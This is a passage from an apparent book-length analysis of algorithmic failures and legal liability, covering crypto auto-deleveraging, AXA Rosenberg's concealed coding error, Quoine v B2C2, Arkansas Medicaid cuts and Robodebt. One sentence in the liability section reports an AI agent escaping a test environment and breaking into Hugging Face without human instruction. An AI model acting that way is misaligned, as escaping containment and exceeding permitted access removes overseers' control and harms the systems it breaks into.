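
Most trading in crypto derivatives is in *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Regular payments between the long and short sides keep the contract's price close to the coin's. *Fundamentals of Perpetual Futures* (2022) traces the idea to the economist Robert Shiller in 1993.

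Traders like these contracts because they require little margin. According to *Autodeleveraging* (2025), some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their own money, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share index futures in Chicago. At 125 times, a trader with $1,000 can hold a $125,000 position and loses the full $1,000 if the price moves 0.8% against them.

An exchange normally closes a losing position before the trader's margin runs out. In a fast fall there may be no buyers, and the position then loses more than the trader has. Exchanges keep reserves to cover such losses. If the reserves are not enough, or the exchange prefers not to use them, it can use *auto-deleveraging*, which cancels the loser's contracts against those of winning traders. This is possible because every long position is matched by short positions of the same total size. The winners keep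 their profit up to that point but lose the position, whether or not they wanted to close it.

NSCC would share a failed member's losses among brokers that had joined it and paid into its fund. A crypto exchange has no such members, and its customers are often individuals, so it makes customers with profitable positions cover the remaining losses. Forced closures had already led to a lawsuit against the Singapore exchange Quoine.

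On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and crypto prices collapsed. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced liquidations in 24 hours. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes auto-deleveraging across the major exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid. Auto-deleveraging closed about $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes on Hyperliquid alone.

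### A ranking of three traders

Hyperliquid's documentation gives the index that decides who goes first:

index = (current price / entry price) × (position value / account value)

The first part rises with the trader's percentage gain, and the second is the trader's leverage. The price ratio as written is for a long position. A short position gains when the price falls, so the example below inverts the ratio.

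Ana, Ben and Cleo are each short 1,000 coins. The price has fallen to $80, so each position is worth $80,000.

| Trader | Sold at | Profit so far | Account value, including profit | Price ratio | Leverage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $100 | $20,000 | $25,000 | 1.25 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Cleo | $160 | $80,000 | $100,000 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Ana | $100 | $20,000 | $80,000 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

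If the exchange has to cancel 1,500 coins' worth of losing contracts, it closes all of Ben's position and half of Cleo's. Cleo is behind Ben in the queue even though she has made four times as much as he has. Ana made the same trade as Ben but keeps her position because she put up more money.

Now suppose Ben had deposited another $50,000. His index would be about 1.33, so the exchange would close Cleo's position first, and she would lose all of it because of Ben's deposit. Even if she knew the formula, she couldn't predict this without also knowing how much the exchange would have to close, what every other winner had in their account, and what the price would be at the time.

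The harm from a closure depends on why the trader held the position. If Ben was betting on a fall, the exchange has locked in his profit, and he may be grateful if the price rebounds. If Cleo also owned 1,000 coins and held the short position to protect herself, closing half of it leaves 500 coins exposed. A further fall to $60 would cost her $10,000 that she thought she was insured against. The formula doesn't account for this difference, and couldn't easily do so, because traders may hold the other side of a hedge on another exchange.

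### What publication achieved

Hyperliquid and Binance differ in how much outsiders can see. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* points out that Hyperliquid publishes both its rule and the running record of accounts and trades the rule applies to. Researchers can therefore reconstruct in detail what it did on 10 October. They can't do this for Binance, which doesn't release a full record of the accounts behind each decision.

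A Hyperliquid trader could therefore, in principle, have seen the inputs as well as the rule. But they would have needed software that recalculated everyone's index while prices were collapsing, and even that would not have shown how far the price would fall next. The record is more useful after the event, when a trader who lost a position can use it to check that the exchange followed its rule, and outsiders can use it to examine whether the rule was a good one.

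The answers so far count against any simple queue. *Autodeleveraging* argues that no method can fully achieve three aims at once: keeping the exchange solvent, protecting its future revenue and treating traders fairly. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* treats the exchange's problem as a series of decisions made without knowing what comes next, so the exchange cannot fully predict the result of its own rule either. It may become insolvent if it closes too few positions, while closing too many takes positions from profitable traders unnecessarily.

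The harm on 10 October therefore differed from Robinhood's. Robinhood could have avoided much of its trouble by reading a formula, because it had already estimated the main input. Most traders on Hyperliquid could not have predicted their place in the queue, but they could have known that the queue existed. Someone had to bear the loss, and the exchange had decided in advance that in an emergency it would be traders with profitable positions. Knowing the rule mainly gave traders a reason to borrow less or to spread a hedge over several exchanges, but neither step would have removed the risk.

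Exchanges can reduce this opacity a little by telling traders their place in the queue for auto-deleveraging. Binance shows each customer an indicator of their priority, so they can learn their rough rank without seeing other accounts. This warns them in time to add money or reduce a position. But the indicator doesn't show how far down the queue the exchange will go, so a trader near the front may never have a position closed on a calm day, and one near the back may have one closed on a day like 10 October.

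## AXA Rosenberg, Quoine v B2C2 and the law on who knew

The legal consequences of a software error often depend on who knew about it and when. At the investment firm AXA Rosenberg, a coding error went unnoticed for two years, and when it was found, the firm's co-founder told staff to keep it secret. At the Singapore crypto exchange Quoine, programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. No person had approved the trades, so judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

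### A scaling error at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions such as pension funds, using software that chose shares largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes the software's three parts. The Alpha Model assessed companies' earnings and valuations, the Risk Model measured the risks of holding their shares, and the Optimizer balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. The risks included those specific to a single company and *common factor* risks, which affect many shares at once, such as a bad year for airlines or trouble in one country.

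In April 2007 the firm introduced a new Risk Model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the Optimizer. Some parts of the Risk Model sent figures as decimals and others as percentages, but because of the programmers' error, the Optimizer did not convert the decimals to percentages before comparing them. A risk of 5% that arrived as 0.05 would have counted as 0.05%, a hundredth of its true size. The Optimizer therefore gave almost no weight to common factor risks, and could put too much of a client's money into one industry.

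The firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the error, and nobody independently checked the two programmers' work. Only a small "micro group" led by the co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, had full access to the code. Clients complained that their portfolios were doing badly and were too exposed to certain industries, but they had no way to trace either problem to a missing conversion.

### From ignorance to concealment

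In June 2009 an employee compared the next version of the Risk Model with the current one, noticed odd results and found the error. The employee wanted to correct it immediately, but Rosenberg told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and wait for the new version, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The error enters the code, and nobody knows |
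| Late June 2009 | Rosenberg and a few colleagues learn of it |
| Early September 2009 | Staff admit it to a London team that has been investigating clients' complaints |
| 24 September 2009 | A committee approves a change that corrects American portfolios, but some members do not know they are correcting an error |
| Early October 2009 | Rosenberg tells the board he is "not aware of significant" mistakes |
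| Late October to early November 2009 | The firm corrects the remaining portfolios |
| Late November 2009 | An employee tells the group's chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | The firm tells SEC examiners on the day they arrive |
| 15 April 2010 | The firm tells clients |

Rosenberg knew about the error from late June 2009. His lawyer said that he had never intended to harm clients or to benefit himself, according to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life*. That may be true, but he did intend to keep the error from clients. The model's opacity made this easier. Staff blamed market volatility for the poor results, and clients who could not see the code had little reason to doubt them. Some of the staff may have believed this explanation, since so few people knew about the error.

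In 2011 AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay clients $217 million and to pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC's fraud charges were mainly about the concealment and the false statements that followed it, but also covered misleading claims, some made before June 2009, about the firm's internal controls. The SEC treated the undetected error separately, as a failure to have reasonable procedures for checking that the model worked as promised.

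The $217 million covers the periods before and after June 2009, and the SEC's order did not divide the total between them. A consulting firm estimated, month by month, how much extra common factor risk the error had added to each account and how that had affected its returns. For example, if the error put an extra 5% of a portfolio into banks, and bank shares did 10 percentage points worse than the alternatives that month, the client lost about 0.5%. The estimates for each account ran until AXA Rosenberg had corrected it, and the consultants found losses in 608 of 1,421 portfolios.

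The press release, SEC (2011), attributes the whole loss to the failure to tell clients until April 2010. This cannot be right, because the error ran for about 26 months before anyone found it. After that, it ran for another three months in American portfolios and a little over four in the others. If the losses had built up at a steady rate, the concealment would account for 10% to 14% of them, or roughly $22 million to $30 million. The true share could be very different, because the period included the 2008 financial crisis and the losses depended on which industries did badly.

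From November 2009 the error did no further damage, but clients still lacked information they needed to decide whether to stay. Stempel reports in *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* that the firm's assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error. The $65 million settlement, with investors who had sued, was in addition to the $217 million. Charette, in a commentary for IEEE Spectrum, calls the case proof that a cover-up is at least as bad as the error. That is a fair judgement of the people involved, but clients probably lost more money before anyone knew of the error than during the cover-up.

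### Thirteen trades on Quoine

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether (ETH) against bitcoin (BTC). Nobody received a warning, because someone had switched off the error messages. These facts come from the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

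Over six days other traders used up most of the remaining orders. One of them, B2C2, was a market maker whose program normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback price, which he called a "deep price", to keep the program running when there were too few orders. It was 10 BTC for each ETH sold, while the market price was about 0.04 BTC.

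The shortage of orders also affected customers who had borrowed ETH from Quoine. The exchange calculated the cost of repaying each loan from the offers still available. If a customer owed 100 ETH, repayment would cost 4 BTC at the market price. But if the only offers left averaged 0.2 BTC per ETH, the exchange would put the cost at 20 BTC and conclude that the customer was close to default. On 19 April it reached this conclusion about two customers and automatically bought ETH for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

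The customers received about 309 ETH, worth roughly 12 BTC, and the exchange charged them 3,092 BTC. One of them, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 BTC, but the exchange did not check whether it could cover the charge. Early the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back.

B2C2 sued because its agreement with Quoine made completed orders irreversible. A month earlier, Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that it had not given users enough notice for this to become part of the agreement. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake.

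### The programmer's state of mind

In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew of the mistake. A court can set the contract aside if the other side did not know but should have, and acted unconscionably. Both rules were hard to apply to trades that programs had made overnight.

Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so it did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The majority asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. He did not need to foresee the exact mistake, only its type. Anything he learned later, up to the moment of the trade, also counted. If he had heard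 about the broken Quoter Program on 18 April and left his own program running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost.

The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and had not considered in any detail how it might happen. The majority accepted this and thought he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" to expect such trades. They also held that the customers had wrongly assumed Quoine's exchange would work properly, that this was not a mistake about a term of the contract, and that B2C2 was not responsible for it. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

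Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and Boonen's own email made the answer obvious. He objected that the majority's test required a programmer to know in advance that a trade at the fallback price could only result from a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every consequence of an obvious malfunction.

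The majority thought it artificial to imagine a person inspecting trades that both sides had agreed to leave to programs. Their approach also gives traders more certainty, because an odd price is not always an obvious error. A trade at 250 times the market price is an easy case, but one at twice the market price during a crash would not be. Reversing trades can affect other people. Before Quoine acted, B2C2's program had already sold, on other exchanges, slightly under a third of the amount of bitcoin it received in the trades. Mance accepted that courts should protect third parties, but neither side had argued that these sales prevented a reversal.

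The result seems right, mainly because Quoine caused the failure and could have put a clear cancellation rule in its agreement. Mance replied that people could also avoid most other disputes about mistakes with better contracts, and that courts still help them. But Quoine, not its customers, had failed to write the clause. The customers had relied on Quoine's systems, and if the trades stood, their best hope was a claim against Quoine, whose agreement disclaimed responsibility for users' losses.

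### Whether the test can work for programs that learn

The majority's test depends on tracing a price back to someone's decision. Suppose B2C2 had trained a program to earn as much as possible, and it had learned to ask for 10 BTC whenever other orders disappeared. Nobody would have chosen that price or had a reason for it, and the programmers could truthfully say that they only wanted the program to make money. The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence systems that could be said, in the court's paraphrase, to have "a mind of their own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls the question of whose mental state matters in such cases the "Knowledge Issue".

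Whether a program is deterministic may be the wrong test. A trained neural network can give the same answer to the same input every time, as could the trained programs in the collusion simulations. Its developers may still be unable to predict what it will do in a situation they have not tested. Boonen's state of mind was relevant because he had picked the number himself.

The legal test could still catch some operators of learned programs, since it covers types of mistake and anything people learn before the trade. If testers saw a program making most of its profit from other traders' errors, and the firm used it anyway, the firm would have much the same knowledge as a programmer who had written that strategy. But a firm that didn't test its program would know less and might be safer in court. The judges treated deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, but this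 applies only if the firm already had reason to suspect something.

Agents widen the gap. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish between choosing a goal, which the user does, and choosing how to reach it, which the user leaves to the agent. A user who tells an agent to sell some ether for the best price may know nothing about the offers it makes. Mance's test is better suited to this because it concerns the circumstances of the trade and does not require anyone to explain the program. It would be less useful if an agent exploited an error too subtle for a reasonable trader to recognise.

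Reed and colleagues describe a model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, that binds the user of an automated system to its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. This resembles Mance's approach, but the outcome in a case like Quoine would depend on timing. B2C2 realised what had happened within hours, but nobody there was watching when the programs made the trades.

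### Bathaee on intent and causation

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that these difficulties extend across much of American law. Courts usually infer intent from emails, memos, testimony and ordinary assumptions about how people behave. A black-box system leaves no such evidence of its reasons, and the people who built it may not have foreseen what it would do. Bathaee describes three kinds of legal test that this could defeat:

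- **Effect intent.** A claim of market manipulation may require proof that a trader meant to move prices. An operator who did not know what the program would do had no such purpose.
- **Basis intent.** Some laws examine a person's reasons for acting, and nobody may be able to discover the reasons behind a model's output.
- **Gatekeeping intent.** Some claims can succeed only if there was intent, such as constitutional claims of discrimination, which require proof of a discriminatory purpose.

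Legal tests for causation have a similar weakness. Courts often hold people responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and an operator may be unable to foresee a solution that the system found by itself.

AXA Rosenberg shows that this argument has limits. The SEC's evidence was about what Rosenberg said in meetings, so the SEC did not need to find intent in the model. That evidence would have been just as damning if the software had been a neural network. The consultants could also estimate the harm by comparing accounts' actual risks with the risks they should have had. That method requires knowing clearly what the system was supposed to do, but it does not always require explaining how the system works.

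Kim (2023) objects more broadly, in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, that describing AI as autonomous and unpredictable can distract courts from the people who decide how to use it. On this view, the main difficulty is that many people's conduct contributes to the harm. This fits both cases quite well, since people's choices about testing, passwords and warnings mattered more than any unpredictable behavior by the programs. But both programs followed rules that people had written. Bathaee's argument is stronger for a trading program that has learned to avoid competition, because its operators may only have told it to seek profit.

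### Negligence, strict liability and duties to know

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Courts would largely keep the existing tests where a person makes the decision with a model's help. If a system acts alone, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users had set and how carefully they had monitored it. A firm that let an opaque program trade without limits or supervision would be more exposed to liability than one that had monitored it closely.

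This is close to negligence, which depends on whether someone took reasonable care, not on what they intended. Some of the SEC's charges against AXA Rosenberg's parent company required only negligence. Foresight is again a difficulty, and Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. How serious this is depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. No one at Knight Capital expected that morning's particular fault, but a runaway router was a known danger. Similarly, an operator can expect a model to go wrong sometimes, and set limits accordingly, even without being able to predict what it will do.

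Under *strict liability*, an operator must pay for harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Bathaee thinks this would work poorly, because people cannot guard against results they cannot foresee, or judge how much financial risk to accept. This seems overstated, because an operator can still use the system less, cap its trades or buy insurance, and an insurer can learn how often such systems fail without understanding each failure. A stronger objection is that strict liability would discourage some useful systems and hold careful and careless operators equally liable for the same accident.

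A duty to know is narrower, requiring an operator to look for problems and allowing the law to punish it for not doing so, whatever it actually knew. The SEC applied such a duty to AXA Rosenberg's code, finding that the firm had not adequately dealt with the risks of developing, testing and changing its model. Regulators can enforce this duty without proving what anyone knew, because they can ask for the test records. It also removes the advantage of remaining ignorant. However, a duty to test does not help with a fault that no reasonable test would find, and Bathaee warns that strict transparency rules could be too expensive for new companies or amount to a ban on some kinds of AI.

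The operator may also lack information that another company has. Reed and colleagues point out that a model's developer may know about weaknesses that its customers don't, but not know how those customers will use the model. They argue that regulators should also hold developers and intermediaries responsible for the risks they help to create. If the law required companies to know about these risks, it would then also need to require them to share what they know.

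### The English statement of 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on harm from AI on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The draft statement defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are hard to predict, its reasoning is opaque and users have limited control over it, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. This definition excludes programs like Boonen's and covers those for which the majority's test in Quoine works least well.

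The taskforce concluded that existing law could deal with most of these harms and that England did not need a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Some of that law still depends on what a person knew. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains how the taskforce would apply *deceit*, the civil wrong of deliberately or recklessly misleading someone. A person would be liable for a false statement generated by AI only if they knew enough about what it would cover and intended others to act on it, or if they were reckless about whether it was true. A manager who knew that a model's risk controls had failed and let a chatbot tell clients they were working could be liable for deceit, while one who had merely neglected to check would probably have to be sued for something else, such as negligence.

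The statement may also leave some victims without a claim against the company that built the model. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee when others use their models. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements, and the Singapore judges discussed one of them in Quoine. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version covers non-delegable duties in more detail. These duties remain with an organisation even if it gives the work to someone else, so an organisation with such a duty would not escape responsibility just by buying a system from a supplier.

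Also in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent acting without direct human instruction had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the incident alongside the English statement. Someone suing for negligence over such a break-in would have to show that a careful developer would have expected something like it, but not that anyone at the company intended it.

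## Benefit cuts in Arkansas and false debts in Australia

AXA Rosenberg's clients and B2C2 had contracts and could afford lawyers. People who depend on public benefits often have only a right to appeal and a letter announcing the decision. Starting in 2016, an algorithm that Arkansas officials reportedly could not explain cut home care for thousands of elderly and disabled people. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on the basis of a calculation simple enough to do on paper.

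### From nurses' judgment to tiers

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for aides in Arkansas who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. For about 17 years, a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services assessed each person and used professional judgment to set their hours of help. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) describes the system that replaced this in January 2016. A nurse still asked 286 questions, but software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers. Each tier had a fixed number of hours, from 6 to 81 a week, and a nurse who disagreed with a person's tier could not change it.

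The algorithm came from InterRAI, a non-profit group of health researchers whose president was Brant Fries of the University of Michigan. According to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), only about 60 of the answers affected the result. The software scored them and sorted people through a flowchart-like series of branches. Nurses scored how much help a person needed, with 3 meaning "limited assistance" and 4 meaning "extensive assistance". For some people, a 3 instead of a 4 on one of a few items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. The algorithm determined how much care one tier received relative to another, but the state chose the number of hours.

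Seven people who sued the state in 2017 had lost an average of 43% of their hours:

| Plaintiff | Main conditions | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Peggy Sanders | Heart failure, kidney disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Marcus Strope | Incomplete tetraplegia | 56 | About 32 | 43% |
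| Winnie Winston | Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | Amputated leg, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Jones testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare meals, and had sat in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated. The others described similar experiences in sworn statements. The cut also reduced the income of Ledgerwood's family, because his mother had given up her job and the state paid her by the hour to care for him.

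These seven were not typical of everyone in the programme. By May 2016 the new system had reduced hours for 47% of the people it had assessed and raised them for 43%. The plaintiffs argued that those with the greatest needs had lost the most. In Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, their lawyers based this partly on about 100 people who had come to them for help, a skewed sample because people who gained hours had no reason to call. But the tiers support the argument. Davis (2018) reports in *Judge* that most recipients were now limited to fewer than 40 hours a week unless they met special criteria, such as using a breathing machine or a feeding tube. Someone who had been getting 56 hours and did not meet those criteria was almost certain to lose hours.

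State officials made the change because they thought leaving the decision to nurses invited favouritism and arbitrary results, although recipients said there was no evidence of this. The federal government, which paid 70% of the cost, approved the new programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. When the state asked in 2018 whether it could return to nurses' discretion, a federal official said no, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

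### What officials and the vendor knew

The department knew it was changing how it set hours, but it did not tell the people affected. In December 2015 it wrote to them that their programme was getting a new name and that "you will continue to receive the same services". Its public notice announced the merger of two programmes and a higher pay rate for personal care. The new method appeared only in the proposed rule, which was part of a 242-page packet. Craig Cloud, who ran the division in charge, admitted in court that the notice had not mentioned it. Officials also did not mention it at a hearing where they asked legislators to approve the rule.

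How well officials understood the algorithm is less certain. Legal Aid of Arkansas reports that Cloud and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand it, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. Legal Aid also says the department admitted losing the data it had used to set the hours for each tier. Legal Aid represented the plaintiffs, and the courts' written rulings neither confirm nor contradict its account. D. Price Marshall, the federal judge who tried the first case, gave his reasons aloud. The written judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), records only who won each claim.

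Events at that trial make the lawyers' account easy to believe. The plaintiff was Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia whose care had fallen from 46 hours a week to 35. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Fries to work out her category from her assessment. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that Fries found the software had put her in a less severe category than it should have. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted the mistake and said the department would restore her hours.

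The company that ran the software, the Center for Information Management, had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which led to wrong results for hundreds of people, usually too few hours. The Markup (2020) also reports that advocates discovered both problems only through the litigation.

The company's president, Douglas Zimmer, told Lecher that the cerebral palsy problem was "an error on our part". He did not call the diabetes problem an error, because New York used the same version of the algorithm and the company had believed it was doing the right thing. Fries would not call the diabetes omission an error either, but he reported to the state that it had hurt about 19% of recipients and that the more common version suited Arkansas slightly better.

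None of these people understood the whole system. The vendor had installed the software but did not realise that it was using the wrong version for Arkansas. Fries understood the algorithm but had not been checking the state's results. The department was responsible for the decisions and apparently understood neither the algorithm nor the software. Buying a system from outside can easily produce this kind of ignorance, but it was avoidable here. Fries needed only a short time to work out Jacobs's category, so the department could have asked for the same check on a few dozen people before it cut anyone's care, and its failure to do so looks like negligence.

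### Why appeals did not correct the errors

At one stage, only nine of 196 people who had appealed against a decision in Arkansas had won. De Liban told Lecher that most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds, and that some of the others may have lost without knowing that their results contained an error.

A recipient given a new number of hours without reasons could argue only that they needed more help. Even if they did, the tier now determined the hours, and a nurse could not change it. To show that the software had chosen the wrong tier, Jacobs would have had to know which answers counted and how the software combined them. Nurses could not tell her. According to De Liban, they usually replied, "It's not me; it's the computer." A hearing officer who knew no more than the nurse could check whether the letter matched the software's output, but not whether the output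 was correct.

After learning of the cerebral palsy error, some department officials suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts. De Liban pointed out that nobody could have appealed against a software fault that the department itself had not found. One official eventually wrote that paying these people for the care they had missed "feels like the right thing to do". A shortage of successful appeals may mean that an agency's decisions are sound or that nobody can tell which ones are wrong.

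Something similar had already happened in Idaho, where around 2011 a new formula cut some disabled people's care budgets by as much as 42%. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A court case forced it to reveal the details, which showed that it had started with badly flawed data, thrown most of it away and built the formula on the rest. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the recipients, said that the officials who heard appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question a result. A federal court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) refers to the court's earlier ruling, upheld on appeal in 2015, that the state's notice had left a recipient "unable to effectively challenge the reduction". People had the same difficulty appealing in both states, although Idaho kept its formula secret deliberately and Arkansas had little understanding of its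 own.

### How much better notices helped

Jacobs won her claim that the department had given her inadequate notice but lost her claim that it had no ascertainable standards for setting hours. Marshall later called the second claim "the core of the case" in an order on legal fees, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2017). The result suggests that an algorithm can meet the legal requirement for a definite standard even if the officials using it cannot explain it, as long as they give people specific reasons for a cut.

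The department began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. If a nurse mistakenly records that a man no longer needs help to eat, he can see the change and dispute it. But if the software mishandled a woman's cerebral palsy, her diagnosis would be recorded correctly in both years and the list would not reveal the error. To find it, someone would need the full sorting rules and her answers to work out her tier independently, as Fries did for Jacobs.

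Better notices did not necessarily restore care, either. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her hours of care cut from 56 to 32. She got them back after Marshall's ruling, but lost them again after the department improved its notices and restarted the algorithm. The department later reinstated them without explanation, around the time the cerebral palsy error came to light.

Most of the harm probably came from the number of hours the state had chosen for each tier. The diabetes omission hurt about 19% of recipients, while 47% of those assessed by May 2016 had lost hours, so the omission could account for at most about two-fifths of the cuts. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds more, but Legal Aid put the number of people with reduced hours at about 4,000. De Liban thought the larger issue was that the state did not give people enough help.

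Fries had recommended letting existing recipients keep their old hours, or at least changing them gradually, and giving staff some room to adjust the results. He said the state ignored this advice. Like a loss limit at Knight Capital, these measures would have reduced the damage from a bad result even if nobody understood its cause.

The seven plaintiffs won in the state courts because the department had not properly announced the new method. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, and agreed with the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, that appealing within the department would have been futile. On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule. The department responded with an emergency rule, which he blocked a week later. The department complained that it now had no approved way to set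 hours and so could not accept new people into the programme. A new, properly adopted rule took effect that October. The state's appeal then had no practical purpose, and the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed it in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

The lawsuits gave the public a chance to comment on the state's method but did not stop the state from using software to assess people. In another case, three disabled people who had lost services after a computerised assessment complained that the department had not waited for the outcome of their appeals. The department settled for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

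### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, was intended to recover overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, describes it as a 2015 budget measure covering payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported to it with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office.

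Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave one total for the year. The scheme therefore used *income averaging*, which divides a year's pay by 26 and assumes that the person earned the same amount every fortnight.

For example, suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar they earn above that. Mia earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings.

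| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she receives | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | No claim | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The $50 comes from 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100). Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment adds up to $5,850, although Mia owes nothing.

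Averaging would give the right answer for another claimant, Tom, if he had earned $1,000 every fortnight and reported nothing while claiming. He would owe exactly $5,850. But Mia and Tom have the same annual pay, so the annual figure cannot be used to tell which of them owes money. Averaging would also give the correct total for someone who claimed all year and whose pay varied between $100 and $1,100 a fortnight, because each extra dollar in that range reduces the benefit by 50 cents whenever they earn it. It can give the wrong total for people who move between work and benefits during the year, as many unemployment claimants do.

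The department expected recipients to explain any difference between the two sets of figures, and used the average if they did not reply or could not supply better records. Someone contacted in 2016 might have needed payslips from 2010, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. Mia would have had a further problem, because employers do not issue payslips for fortnights in which a person did not work. Robodebt in effect left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although normally whoever claims a debt has to prove it.

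In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement with the victims, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy put the wrongly claimed debts at A$1.76 billion or more, an average of roughly A$4,000 for each of about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

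In November 2019 the government conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt. That month it also announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts.

### Warnings inside the government

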